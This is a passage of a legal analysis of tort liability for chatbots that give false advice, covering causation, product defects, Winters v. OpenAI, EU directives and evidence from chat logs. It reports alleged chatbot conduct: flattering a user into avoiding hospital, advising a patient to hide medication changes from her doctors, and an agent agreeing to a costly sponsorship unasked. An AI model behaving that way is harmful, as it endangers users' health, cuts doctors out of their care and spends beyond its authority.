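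Treating reliance as part of causation still helps claimants. Under section 311 of the Restatement, someone who is negligently given false information must have relied on it reasonably to recover. In product liability, the user's reliance only has to be foreseeable, and unreasonable reliance usually counts as shared fault. California has reduced strict liability damages for shared fault since Daly v. General Motors (1978). Suppose a jury finds that a user was unreasonable to trust a chatbot and assigns her 40% of the fault. For a $100,000 injury, she would recover nothing under section 311 and $60,000 in a California product case.

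Product law also has a rule on false statements, section 402B of the same Restatement, which keeps the traditional reliance requirement. A seller who misdescribes a product to the public is liable for physical harm to consumers who justifiably relied on the description, even if the seller was honest and careful. The rule could apply to an advertisement that called an AI assistant safe for medical questions, if a court accepted that software is a "chattel" (a movable thing).

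### Design defects and missing warnings

A design defect affects every copy of a product. California's Supreme Court held in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978) that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must justify the design. Many other states instead require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

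The consumer test appeals to claimants because it requires little technical evidence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes its use in Raine v. OpenAI, a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself. But California courts reserve the test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, but few could say how often a chatbot should recognise a blood clot.

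The risk-benefit test therefore seems more suitable for wrong medical answers. Suppose a chatbot has a million health conversations a month, of which 1,000 describe an emergency, and it fails to recommend urgent care in 500 of those. A more cautious design would fail in only 100, but it would also send 20,000 people to a doctor unnecessarily, at $150 a visit. If one missed emergency in 20 leads to an avoidable injury worth $500,000, the cautious design prevents 20 injuries worth $10 million and costs $3 million. A court could reasonably call the existing design defective. If the cautious design sent 100,000 people to the doctor unnecessarily, it would cost $15 million, and the existing design would pass the test. The one-in-20 figure depends on reliance, because it reflects how many users stay at home when the chatbot reassures them.

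A claimant might also argue that a false answer is a manufacturing defect, like the flaw that makes one bottle in a million explode. The manufacturer is liable for injuries from such a flaw however careful it was. But a defective bottle departs from its design, whereas a language model generates true and false answers by the same process. If courts accepted the argument, a developer would be liable for every injury that a wrong answer caused, even if no better design existed.

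In a failure-to-warn claim, the defect is the lack of an adequate warning about a danger that the manufacturer knew or could have known about. The general disclaimers that companies use as a defence can therefore become evidence against them if they were too vague or easy to miss. With a chatbot, this claim partly overlaps with the complaint that the answer was wrong. For example, the most useful warning for someone describing the symptoms of a clot is "go to hospital now", which is also the right answer.

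### The heeding presumption

A claimant who complains of a missing warning must show that an adequate one would have made a difference, meaning that she would have noticed it, believed it and changed what she did. As with reliance, the main evidence is her own testimony, which may not exist if the injury was fatal.

Many American courts apply the heeding presumption, which assumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning. It comes from a comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts that protected manufacturers by letting a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. In Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs (1972), the Texas Supreme Court reasoned that the same assumption should help the user when the seller gave no warning. New Jersey's highest court adopted the presumption in Coffman v. Keene (1993), an asbestos case, partly to encourage manufacturers to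 warn and partly to avoid speculative testimony.

The presumption that users would have obeyed a warning is more a policy choice than a description of how people behave. Few participants in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues checked the sources beside an answer, so a court that presumed every user would have obeyed a notice to check important answers would usually be wrong. The presumption would be right much more often for a specific instruction to call an ambulance.

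Manufacturers can rebut the presumption with evidence that the user never read the product's existing warnings, already knew the danger, or ignored similar advice from someone else. In General Motors v. Saenz (1993), a case about an overloaded truck, the Texas Supreme Court refused to presume that people who had disregarded the printed weight limits would have obeyed a better warning. Such evidence is a serious problem for chatbot users because the service has usually displayed some warning, and the chat log may contain others.

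California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, has not adopted the presumption. One of its appeals courts declined to do so in Huitt v. Southern California Gas (2010), a case about a gas explosion. Claimants in California need evidence that a warning would have reached the user and changed the outcome.

### Flight charts, mushrooms and horseradish

Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have disagreed for decades about whether information can be one. Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981) arose from a 1964 crash near Las Vegas that killed 29 people. Jeppesen's landing chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings of the same size. The first covered 15 miles and the second only three, so a pilot could misread how far from the airport it was safe to descend. Every number on the chart was correct, but the Ninth Circuit agreed that the chart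 was a defective product because its purpose was to let pilots understand the numbers at a glance.

The same court went further in Brocklesby v. United States (1985), holding Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately showed a landing procedure the government had got wrong. Applied to AI, that reasoning would defeat a developer's argument that its system only repeated an error from a website.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had eaten mushrooms sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* for strict product liability and negligence. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. It compared a flight chart to a compass, because people use both as tools, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a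 product.

A chatbot resembles both the chart and the encyclopedia. A person who photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible is using the software as an instrument, as a pilot uses a chart, but the answer is a paragraph that could have appeared in the encyclopedia. A stronger reason to treat the system as a tool is that its developer can test it on 10,000 mushroom photographs and measure how often it is wrong. However, users also ask it for opinions, stories and arguments, for which a defect is hard to define, and this is the stronger reason to treat it like the book.

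In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that a risk assessment tool was not a product under New Jersey law. New Jersey courts used the tool in deciding whom to release before trial, and a mother sued, alleging that a man released under that system had murdered her son. The court reasoned that the tool was neither a tangible item nor distributed commercially, and that information and recommendations are not products.

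The European Union's highest court reached a similar result in VI v. Krone (2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed a herbal tip for rheumatic pain that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and claimed €4,400. The court held that the newspaper was not defective, because its advice was a service unconnected with the characteristics of the printed paper, and the directive on defective products did not cover services.

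Krone is weaker authority for chatbots than it looks, because generating the advice is the software's main function, and a court could not contrast that advice with a physical medium such as ink and paper. But if a newspaper and a chatbot gave the same bad tip, imposing strict liability only for the chatbot would need a justification. One possible justification is scale, though a national newspaper also has many readers. A stronger one is that the chatbot answers a particular person who has described her own ankle. But a human doctor does this too, and is normally liable only for carelessness.

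### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, is the most cited American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product, but lawyers interpret it differently. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes it as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to apply strict liability to software. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the judge rejected the argument that software can never be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question is still open and that the case settled before the court reached the merits.

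The ruling supports a middle reading. The judge held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of a way to report harmful content.

That distinction creates a dilemma for a claimant harmed by a false answer. If she complains about the sentence itself, she can easily explain how it hurt her, but the sentence is an expression within the app. A complaint about the design, such as warnings that disappear in long conversations, gives her a product defect, but she must also prove that the design led to the sentence. Plaintiffs in the health suits against OpenAI mostly complain about the design.

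### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for his pulmonary embolism, sued in San Francisco in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reported that his is the first known suit to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice. The following account comes from his complaint in *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), and no court has tested it.

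Winters began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. He had spent about two years seeing doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms. When he asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By the following spring it was giving him personal treatment plans. The complaint contains a graph meant to show that advice to see a professional became rarer as he used the service more.

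On 8 June 2025 Winters became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Emergency staff examined him and considered him stable. Once he was home, ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It encouraged him to rest in a recliner and suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. It also described one set of exercises as "a form of worship".

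Winters told ChatGPT that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave" and said that most people, including well-meaning church members, did not understand his path. The last time, he mentioned a tender groin, which ChatGPT called "very likely another minor piece of the long story". Hours later, on 13 July, he was in intensive care with large clots in both lungs. He says he has since lost his career, ministry and home.

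The complaint has eight claims. The main ones are strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn. The alleged design defects include a humanlike manner, flattery, stored memories of the user and the lack of a mechanism to end dangerous medical conversations. Winters alleges that the defects made it foreseeable that a vulnerable user would rely on the advice, and that "this reliance, in turn," led to his injury. He does not treat reliance as a separate requirement.

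#### Two routes from the answer to the embolism

The complaint allows two explanations for the immobility that, according to Winters's doctors, caused his embolism. The chatbot's advice to stay in the recliner may have kept him still, but he also says he could hardly move around his home without feeling faint. He would therefore have to show that, without the chatbot, he would have moved more or received preventive treatment.

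In the other scenario, he already had small clots in June, and they caused the dizziness. His doctors thought this possible. The chatbot's mistake would then have delayed the diagnosis, and he would need to prove that without it he would have gone to hospital and doctors there would have found the clots. OpenAI can point out that the emergency staff found nothing alarming on 8 June. Winters can reply that a brief examination after a fainting spell is no substitute for a lung scan, and that five more weeks of symptoms would have given doctors more to investigate.

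He can plead both explanations. In California, a defect need only be a "substantial factor" in the injury, even if there were other causes, but it generally does not qualify if the same injury would have happened anyway. The exchange about his groin is the easiest to connect with a specific danger, because tenderness there can be a sign of a clot in a vein. But it came so late that correct advice might have made the embolism less severe without preventing it.

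The warnings from his church could help either side. They suggest that Winters would have ignored a better notice from OpenAI too, and the claimants in Saenz lost on that argument. But by his account, the chatbot gave him reasons to disregard the warnings, so the fact that he did is also evidence of how strongly it influenced him. His wife, a registered nurse, could be an important witness on whether he would otherwise have sought care.

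#### Weak points in the complaint

The complaint compares medical conversations with requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which ChatGPT already refuses. Those refusals show that OpenAI can block some requests automatically, but a song lyric is much easier to recognise than a dangerous symptom. Winters also wants the court to order refusals of all questions about diagnosis and treatment, which would deprive other users of many correct answers. A design that recommended urgent care for certain symptoms would be a more convincing alternative.

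He cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 960 responses to cases written by doctors, the service missed more than half of the emergencies. This result makes an error rate like the one in the risk-benefit example plausible, but the researchers tested a different service from the one Winters used.

Some passages of Winters's complaint fit his case poorly. The paragraph on consumer expectations is about chatbots that encourage delusions, and the complaint seeks damages for "successors-in-interest", although Winters is alive. These passages seem to come from suits over suicides, and his lawyers can probably correct them. A more serious problem affects the claim based on California's ban on AI systems that imply they hold a health care licence. A California court can presume that a company was careless if it violated a safety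 statute, but this ban took effect in January 2026, almost six months after the embolism. Winters also invokes the older ban on practising medicine without a licence, which does not have this timing problem. Even if the presumption applied, it would establish only carelessness, and he would still have to prove the rest of the causal chain.

He also asks the court to order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o. This might protect users, but OpenAI has already withdrawn the model, and lawyers in the related suits may need it to test whether a different design would have given different answers.

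#### OpenAI's answer

The Next Web reports that OpenAI told Futurism that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that it is too simple to treat a chatbot as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions". CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* also reports that OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

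The first part is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI also invites users to upload their medical records to ChatGPT Health. The second part is a causation argument, and OpenAI has already used a more developed version in Raine. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it. In Winters's case, OpenAI could search the log for every reference to a doctor. Winters would naturally reply with his graph of disappearing disclaimers, so both sides will probably argue about when the warnings appeared as well as how many there were.

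### The overdose and epilepsy suits

In May 2026, the family of a college student who died of an overdose sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous combination of substances on the day he died (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). They say ChatGPT refused such questions until an update in 2024. If they can prove this, OpenAI's own earlier version is unusually good evidence of a feasible alternative design. They will have difficulty showing that the student would not have taken the same combination anyway. OpenAI expressed sympathy, said the version he used is no longer available, and repeated that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

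In late October the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026 filed another suit in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). No court has tested whether the reduction contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

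A written schedule is better evidence of reliance than most chatbot users have. If her pharmacy records or remaining pills match it step by step, a jury could infer that she followed it. The alleged advice about secrecy also matters. Companies often argue that a doctor could have prevented the harm, but here the company's chatbot may have kept the doctors uninformed.

### What the courts have decided so far

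The known rulings in the suits against OpenAI do not settle whether ChatGPT is defective or caused any injury. The National Law Review reported that in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, most of them about psychological harm. Under the order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the judge who handles the group will decide whether to add another case. In April a federal judge ruled that a pending state case was not reason enough to dismiss a related suit over a murder and suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In *Raine*, the court has not resolved duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq.

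Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, including four by individuals that will probably join the coordinated group. The suits by Florida and eight other states put similar allegations before courts in nine states besides California. Those states mostly allege deception, so their cases may establish whether OpenAI misled the public without deciding whether an answer injured anyone.

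### The new European directive

European Union Directive 2024/2853 settles part of the question by including software in its definition of a product. Its preamble mentions AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. The new directive replaces the 1985 directive that the court applied in Krone, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law.

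The preamble also says that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. A developer can argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The exclusion is probably better read as applying to content that somebody else wrote and the software merely stores or displays. An AI system that generates unsafe medical advice is itself malfunctioning, whereas an e-reader that displays a bad medical book is working properly. But the directive does not say this outright, and a preamble only guides interpretation, so the EU's court will probably have to decide.

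The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property other than the product itself, and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover pure economic loss or damage to reputation, so neither Moffatt, who overpaid for an air fare, nor the Munich publisher could have used it to recover their losses. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use, but courts can reduce an award if the user was also at fault.

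#### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For a chatbot, this could include the results of pre-release tests of its medical answers and records of similar complaints. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

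The directive requires courts to presume a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The preamble's example of such difficulty is a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

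Suppose a patient in Lyon has a case like that of Winters, and the court finds that the system was defective because it failed to recognise signs of a clot. Harm from delayed treatment is typical of that defect, so the court could presume that the defect caused the harm. Because the presumption links the defect to the damage, it seems to cover the patient's decision to believe the answer and stay at home. That would go further than the heeding presumption, which concerns only warnings. The company could object that the patient's decision has nothing to do with technical complexity, and that he can explain it as well as any other claimant. The objection has some force against the presumption for complex cases, but less against the presumption for typical damage, which does not depend on complexity.

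### The withdrawn directive on fault

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants with a different step by letting courts presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. The presumption would also have covered a failure to produce an output, such as a chatbot's failure to recommend a doctor. For AI systems outside the high-risk categories of the EU's AI Act, it would have applied only if the court considered proving this link excessively difficult.

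The patient in Lyon could have used it to connect careless testing with the reassuring answer. He would still have had to prove that the answer kept him at home and that staying at home injured him.

| Rule | Fault or defect | The fault or defect led to the output | The user acted on the output | The action caused the injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, violation of a safety statute | Presumed (fault) | Claimant proves | Claimant proves | Claimant proves |
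| Heeding presumption, missing warning | Claimant proves | Not relevant | Presumed that a warning would have changed the action | Claimant proves |
| AI Liability Directive, withdrawn | Presumed in some cases if a company withheld evidence | Presumed | Claimant proves | Claimant proves |
| Directive 2024/2853 | Presumed in some cases | Presumed in some cases | Probably included in the presumption of causation | Presumed in some cases |

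The withdrawn proposal would have helped people who lost money because a company carelessly designed or tested its system. In advice cases, though, it arguably dealt with the easier gap, since a chat log usually proves what the output was and the claimant's main difficulty is proving what it changed. A tenant in Lyon who misses a €4,000 grant because of a false answer now gets no help from either directive and depends on French law for every step.

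## Proving what the false output changed

A court can see that the tenant in Lyon read a false answer and did not apply for the €4,000 grant. She must also prove what she would have done without that answer. Lawyers call this imagined alternative the counterfactual, or the baseline, and it can be defined in several ways.

A hypothetical medical case shows how much the baseline matters. On a Friday evening, a man notices flashes of light and a dark shadow at the edge of one eye. He describes them to a chatbot, which wrongly attributes them to eye strain and recommends a week's rest. His retina is detaching, and he needs surgery within a day or two. He waits, loses most of the sight in that eye, and sues the developer. The jury values the injury at $500,000, and eye specialists testify that prompt surgery prevents this loss of sight in 70% of similar cases.

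### Four possible baselines

| In place of the false answer | Chance that he seeks care in time | Chance that he keeps his sight |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer telling him to go to hospital that night | 80% | 56% |
| A refusal that suggests seeing a doctor | 60% | 42% |
| An ordinary web search | 50% | 35% |
| No chatbot or search, only his own judgement | 30% | 21% |

The last column is the middle column multiplied by 70%. Civil courts normally ask whether the wrong more likely than not caused the injury, so he needs more than 50%. He receives $500,000 if the court imagines a correct answer in place of the false one, and nothing if it imagines any of the other alternatives.

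In negligence cases, courts usually set the baseline by imagining that the defendant took the precaution it carelessly omitted, with everything else unchanged. If the man proves that the developer carelessly trained its model to guess when unsure, the baseline is a model that declines to answer, and he loses because the figure is 42%. If he proves that a careful developer would have trained the model to recognise eye emergencies, the baseline is a correct answer. The court should imagine a web search or no help at all only if he argues that no careful company would have offered the chatbot for health questions.

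This is a problem for the claimant, because the guessing is probably the easiest of these faults to prove, since some competing models guess much less. To prove that a careful developer's model would have answered correctly, he needs tests of a better system.

Developers will often prefer to compare the chatbot with a web search, since they can say that the man would have found equally bad advice there. But if the alleged wrong is a flaw in the chatbot, a careful company would still have offered a chatbot, and what he might have found elsewhere matters only if that chatbot would have refused to answer. A web search is also less distinct from a chatbot than it used to be, because the results page now often starts with an AI summary.

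If the chatbot's statement is a binding promise, contract law normally puts the claimant in the position she would have been in if the promise had been kept. She can therefore claim the promised discount even if she would have travelled at full fare anyway.

Even when an error was a but-for cause of a loss, English courts award damages only if the loss falls within the scope of the defendant's duty. In Khan v Meadows (2021), a doctor wrongly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia, a bleeding disorder. She had a son with haemophilia and, by coincidence, autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known the truth, so the error was a but-for cause of the cost of caring for both conditions, about £9 million. The UK Supreme Court awarded only the £1.4 million that related to haemophilia, because that was the risk the doctor had been asked about. Wong expects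 the scope of the duty to be the hardest part of applying the English test to chatbots. The user's question is probably the best evidence of what an answer was for, though people often don't tell a chatbot why they are asking.

### What a 42% chance is worth

Suppose the court decides that a careful developer's chatbot would have refused to answer. The man would then have had a 60% chance of seeking care, and that care would have had a 70% chance of working, so the chance that he would have sought care and it would have worked is 42%.

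| Rule | Chance that counts | Award |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 42% | $0 |
| Proportional payment | 42% | $210,000 |
| More likely than not, presuming that he would have sought care | 70% | $500,000 |

The evidence is the same in all three lines. The heeding presumption works like the last line, and the new European directive's presumption of a causal link may too.

If 100 men were in the same position and 42 of them lost their sight because of the false answer, the losses it caused would total $21 million. The developer would pay nothing under the ordinary rule and $50 million under the presumption. Proportional payment would total $21 million but, as with the heater refunds, it would pay too little to the people the answer harmed. The other 58 would each receive $210,000 for an injury they would have suffered anyway.

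The result also depends on whether the court decides each step separately. A judge who does so might find that the man would probably have gone to hospital, treat that as settled, then find that surgery would probably have worked, and award $500,000 without any presumption. English judges treat a claimant's own decisions this way. In Perry v Raleys Solicitors (2019), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a claimant must show what he would probably have done himself, whereas courts can value what other people might have done as a percentage chance.

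Some courts award damages for a lost chance, mainly when a doctor's mistake has reduced a patient's odds. In Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose stomach cancer when the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival. Massachusetts' highest court approved an award of 37.5% of $875,000, or $328,125. Britain's House of Lords refused such an award in Gregg v Scott (2005), by three votes to two. A delayed cancer diagnosis had cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, but he received nothing because he would probably have died within that time anyway.

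Even the Massachusetts rule would not clearly help the man with the damaged eye. The court confined it to medical malpractice and used statistics about a disease to value the lost chance. The weak point in his case is uncertainty about his own behaviour, for which nobody has statistics. French courts award partial damages for a lost chance more freely, including for failures to inform someone. If the tenant in Lyon had a 60% chance of applying and a 90% chance of approval, she could ask for 54% of the grant, or €2,160, once she had proved the company was at fault.

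### Evidence of what the user would have done

The chat log is usually the best evidence, because it preserves the exact words the man read and his replies. Suppose he had booked an eye examination for Saturday, typed that he would cancel it, and did so four minutes later. The time stamps would be about the strongest evidence possible that the answer led to his decision, and the 60% estimate would look much too low. If he had cancelled an hour before he asked the question, the log would defeat his claim.

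Most logs contain no such evidence, and a man might stay home for a week because he trusted the chatbot or because he avoids doctors. Lawyers would therefore ask how quickly he sought help for earlier symptoms and what he told his family that weekend. His browser history might show that he also read a hospital's page with the correct advice, which would help the developer. If he found the same mistake on another site, searching the web instead of asking the chatbot might not have prevented the harm.

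Conversations after the injury can also matter, for example if a claimant asks a chatbot whether he has a case and mentions that he would probably have waited anyway. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for material prepared for litigation covered a defendant's exchanges with an AI platform. The law firm Steptoe finds this hard to reconcile with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which the court protected AI material that a claimant without a lawyer had prepared for a lawsuit. Until higher courts settle this, claimants would be wise to assume that the company may read such conversations.

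Logs are more complete evidence when an AI agent acts for the user than when a chatbot only gives advice, because with advice the most important step happens in the user's head. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using the record of the interaction as the main evidence of where a task went wrong. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). No human decision came between the agent's message and the demand for money, so a court would not have to guess how he would have reacted to different information.

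### Running the model again

An expert can put the man's question to the same model many times, and then to a safer version of it. The answers will vary because a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, using probabilities it has calculated. One failed attempt to reproduce a falsehood therefore shows little. Walters and his friend could not reproduce ChatGPT's embezzlement story the next day, but if a falsehood appears once in 200 runs, two attempts will miss it 99% of the time.

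Variation between runs also complicates the baseline. Suppose the safer version, in 100 runs, gives 75 correct answers, 20 refusals and 5 wrong answers that would have kept the man at home. Using the percentages from the table of baselines, his chance of seeking care would have been 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 72%. Multiplying that by 70% gives 50.4%, so he wins $500,000. If five of the correct answers had been refusals instead, the result would be 49.7%, and he would get nothing. Two batches of 100 runs can easily differ by that much.

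Running the test 10,000 times would cost little and nearly eliminate this problem. But the calculation would still depend on the 80% and 60% estimates of how he would have reacted, which more runs can't improve.

Rerunning the exchange faithfully requires the whole conversation up to the false answer, anything the service had stored about the user, the developer's hidden instructions and, if the system searched the web, the pages it found that day. It also requires the same model, which the company may have withdrawn, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Courts can order a company to keep a copy for independent testing, and claimants should ask for that early.

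If the model is gone, a claimant may have to argue from the output alone. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that negligence law borrow product liability's malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. This could help the man prove fault without rerunning the model, but it would not help him prove that he would have gone to hospital.

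### Court orders on chat records

Most American rulings on preserving chat logs come from copyright suits by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered the company in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even when users had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

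A conversation that an American user deleted in July 2025 should therefore still exist, but the usual deletion rules apply to one deleted that November. The court issued the order for the publishers' benefit, so a misled user would need a court's help to get the preserved copy. The safest course is for the user to save the conversation and for a lawyer to send the company a written demand to preserve it as soon as a claim seems likely.

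The publishers have also obtained samples of other people's conversations. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to hand over 20 million logs and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample is anonymised and leaves out deleted, temporary and business chats. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Samples like these could show how often a chatbot gave a particular false answer, which would help a large group of claimants prove that an error was widespread. But the samples are anonymous, so nobody can match them to what each reader did next.

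In July 2026 the publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for penalties. They allege, though this is not a court finding, that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, and that it kept deleting conversations after Wang's preservation order. OpenAI has described its limits on sharing logs as a way to protect users' privacy, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

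Under the federal rules, a judge who finds that a company destroyed electronic records in order to deprive its opponent of them may tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable. For the man with the damaged eye, that instruction would help prove what the chatbot told him. It would help less in proving that he would otherwise have gone to hospital, unless his own messages had discussed that.

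The newest order comes from lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Survivors, families and the provincial government accuse OpenAI of negligence. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the killer's ChatGPT conversations on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had argued for secrecy partly under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic messages, but Corley found that the company had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT.

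This matters to third parties, such as a neighbour poisoned by a heater that someone else bought on a chatbot's advice, because the best evidence for their claim is another person's conversation with the chatbot. But the ruling is about publishing records already before the court, so it does not decide when a company must hand over such records.

### When several causes combine

The but-for test can give an odd result when two wrongs have the same effect. Suppose the man had asked two chatbots, and both had blamed eye strain. Each developer could say that he would have stayed at home anyway because of the other's answer, and under a strict but-for test neither would be liable. Models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, so this could be fairly common.

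English law has a principle that covers several wrongdoers whose combined conduct was a but-for cause of the damage. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), there is no reason why it cannot apply to AI. If both developers had been careless, the principle would defeat their excuse. If one had taken every reasonable precaution and its model was wrong anyway, the careless developer could still argue that an innocent mistake would have had the same result.

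Material contribution is a related doctrine. In Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease from silica dust, and his employer was at fault for only some of that dust. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the unlawful dust had contributed materially to the disease. The doctrine would suit an injury that grows worse with each day of delay, if a chatbot caused part of the delay and an overloaded clinic caused the rest. It does not help the man in the 42% case, because he cannot show that the false answer probably changed anything, whereas some of the unlawful dust certainly reached the steelworker's lungs.

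### Professionals who should have checked

Suppose the man phones an optician on Saturday and repeats the chatbot's explanation. She agrees with it without examining him, although his symptoms are well-known signs of an emergency. The developer will argue that her mistake was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation between the false answer and the injury.

Courts are reluctant to accept this argument when the later mistake was ordinary and foreseeable. In Webb v Barclays Bank (2001), a bank employee tripped at work because of the bank's negligence, and a surgeon then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The English Court of Appeal held that the bank was still partly responsible for the amputation and divided the cost, 25% to the bank and 75% to the hospital. On the same split, the developer would bear $125,000 of the man's loss and the optician $375,000, if he could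 prove causation.

The argument is stronger when the professional used the chatbot herself, because the developer can reasonably expect her to use her training and better sources. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports the UK taskforce's view that a professional who does not oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent.

Mata v. Avianca (2023), one of Yao's examples, is an extreme case. Lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended them after others questioned whether they existed. If a client lost a good claim this way, the developer might be partly responsible for the first filing, since citations that look authoritative are easy to trust. Defending the citations after a warning was the lawyers' own choice. The passenger in Mata could not have recovered from the developer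 or the lawyers, because the judge found that he had sued too late, so he would have lost even with genuine citations.

A different problem arises when a careless method leads to a defensible answer. Suppose the man's symptoms had been milder. The optician repeats a chatbot's unchecked advice to wait a week, and the man loses his sight. Some competent opticians would have given the same advice after careful thought. *Care for Chatbots* (Wills, 2025) identifies a deep tension in English and Canadian negligence law over such cases. A court could hold that the optician breached her duty but that the breach did not cause the loss, or that she did not breach her duty.

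The man loses under either explanation, but Wills points out that the choice between them affects whether using a language model can itself be a breach. If it can, the baseline becomes what the optician would have done without the chatbot, and the man could win by showing that she would have sent him to hospital, even if some of her colleagues would not have.

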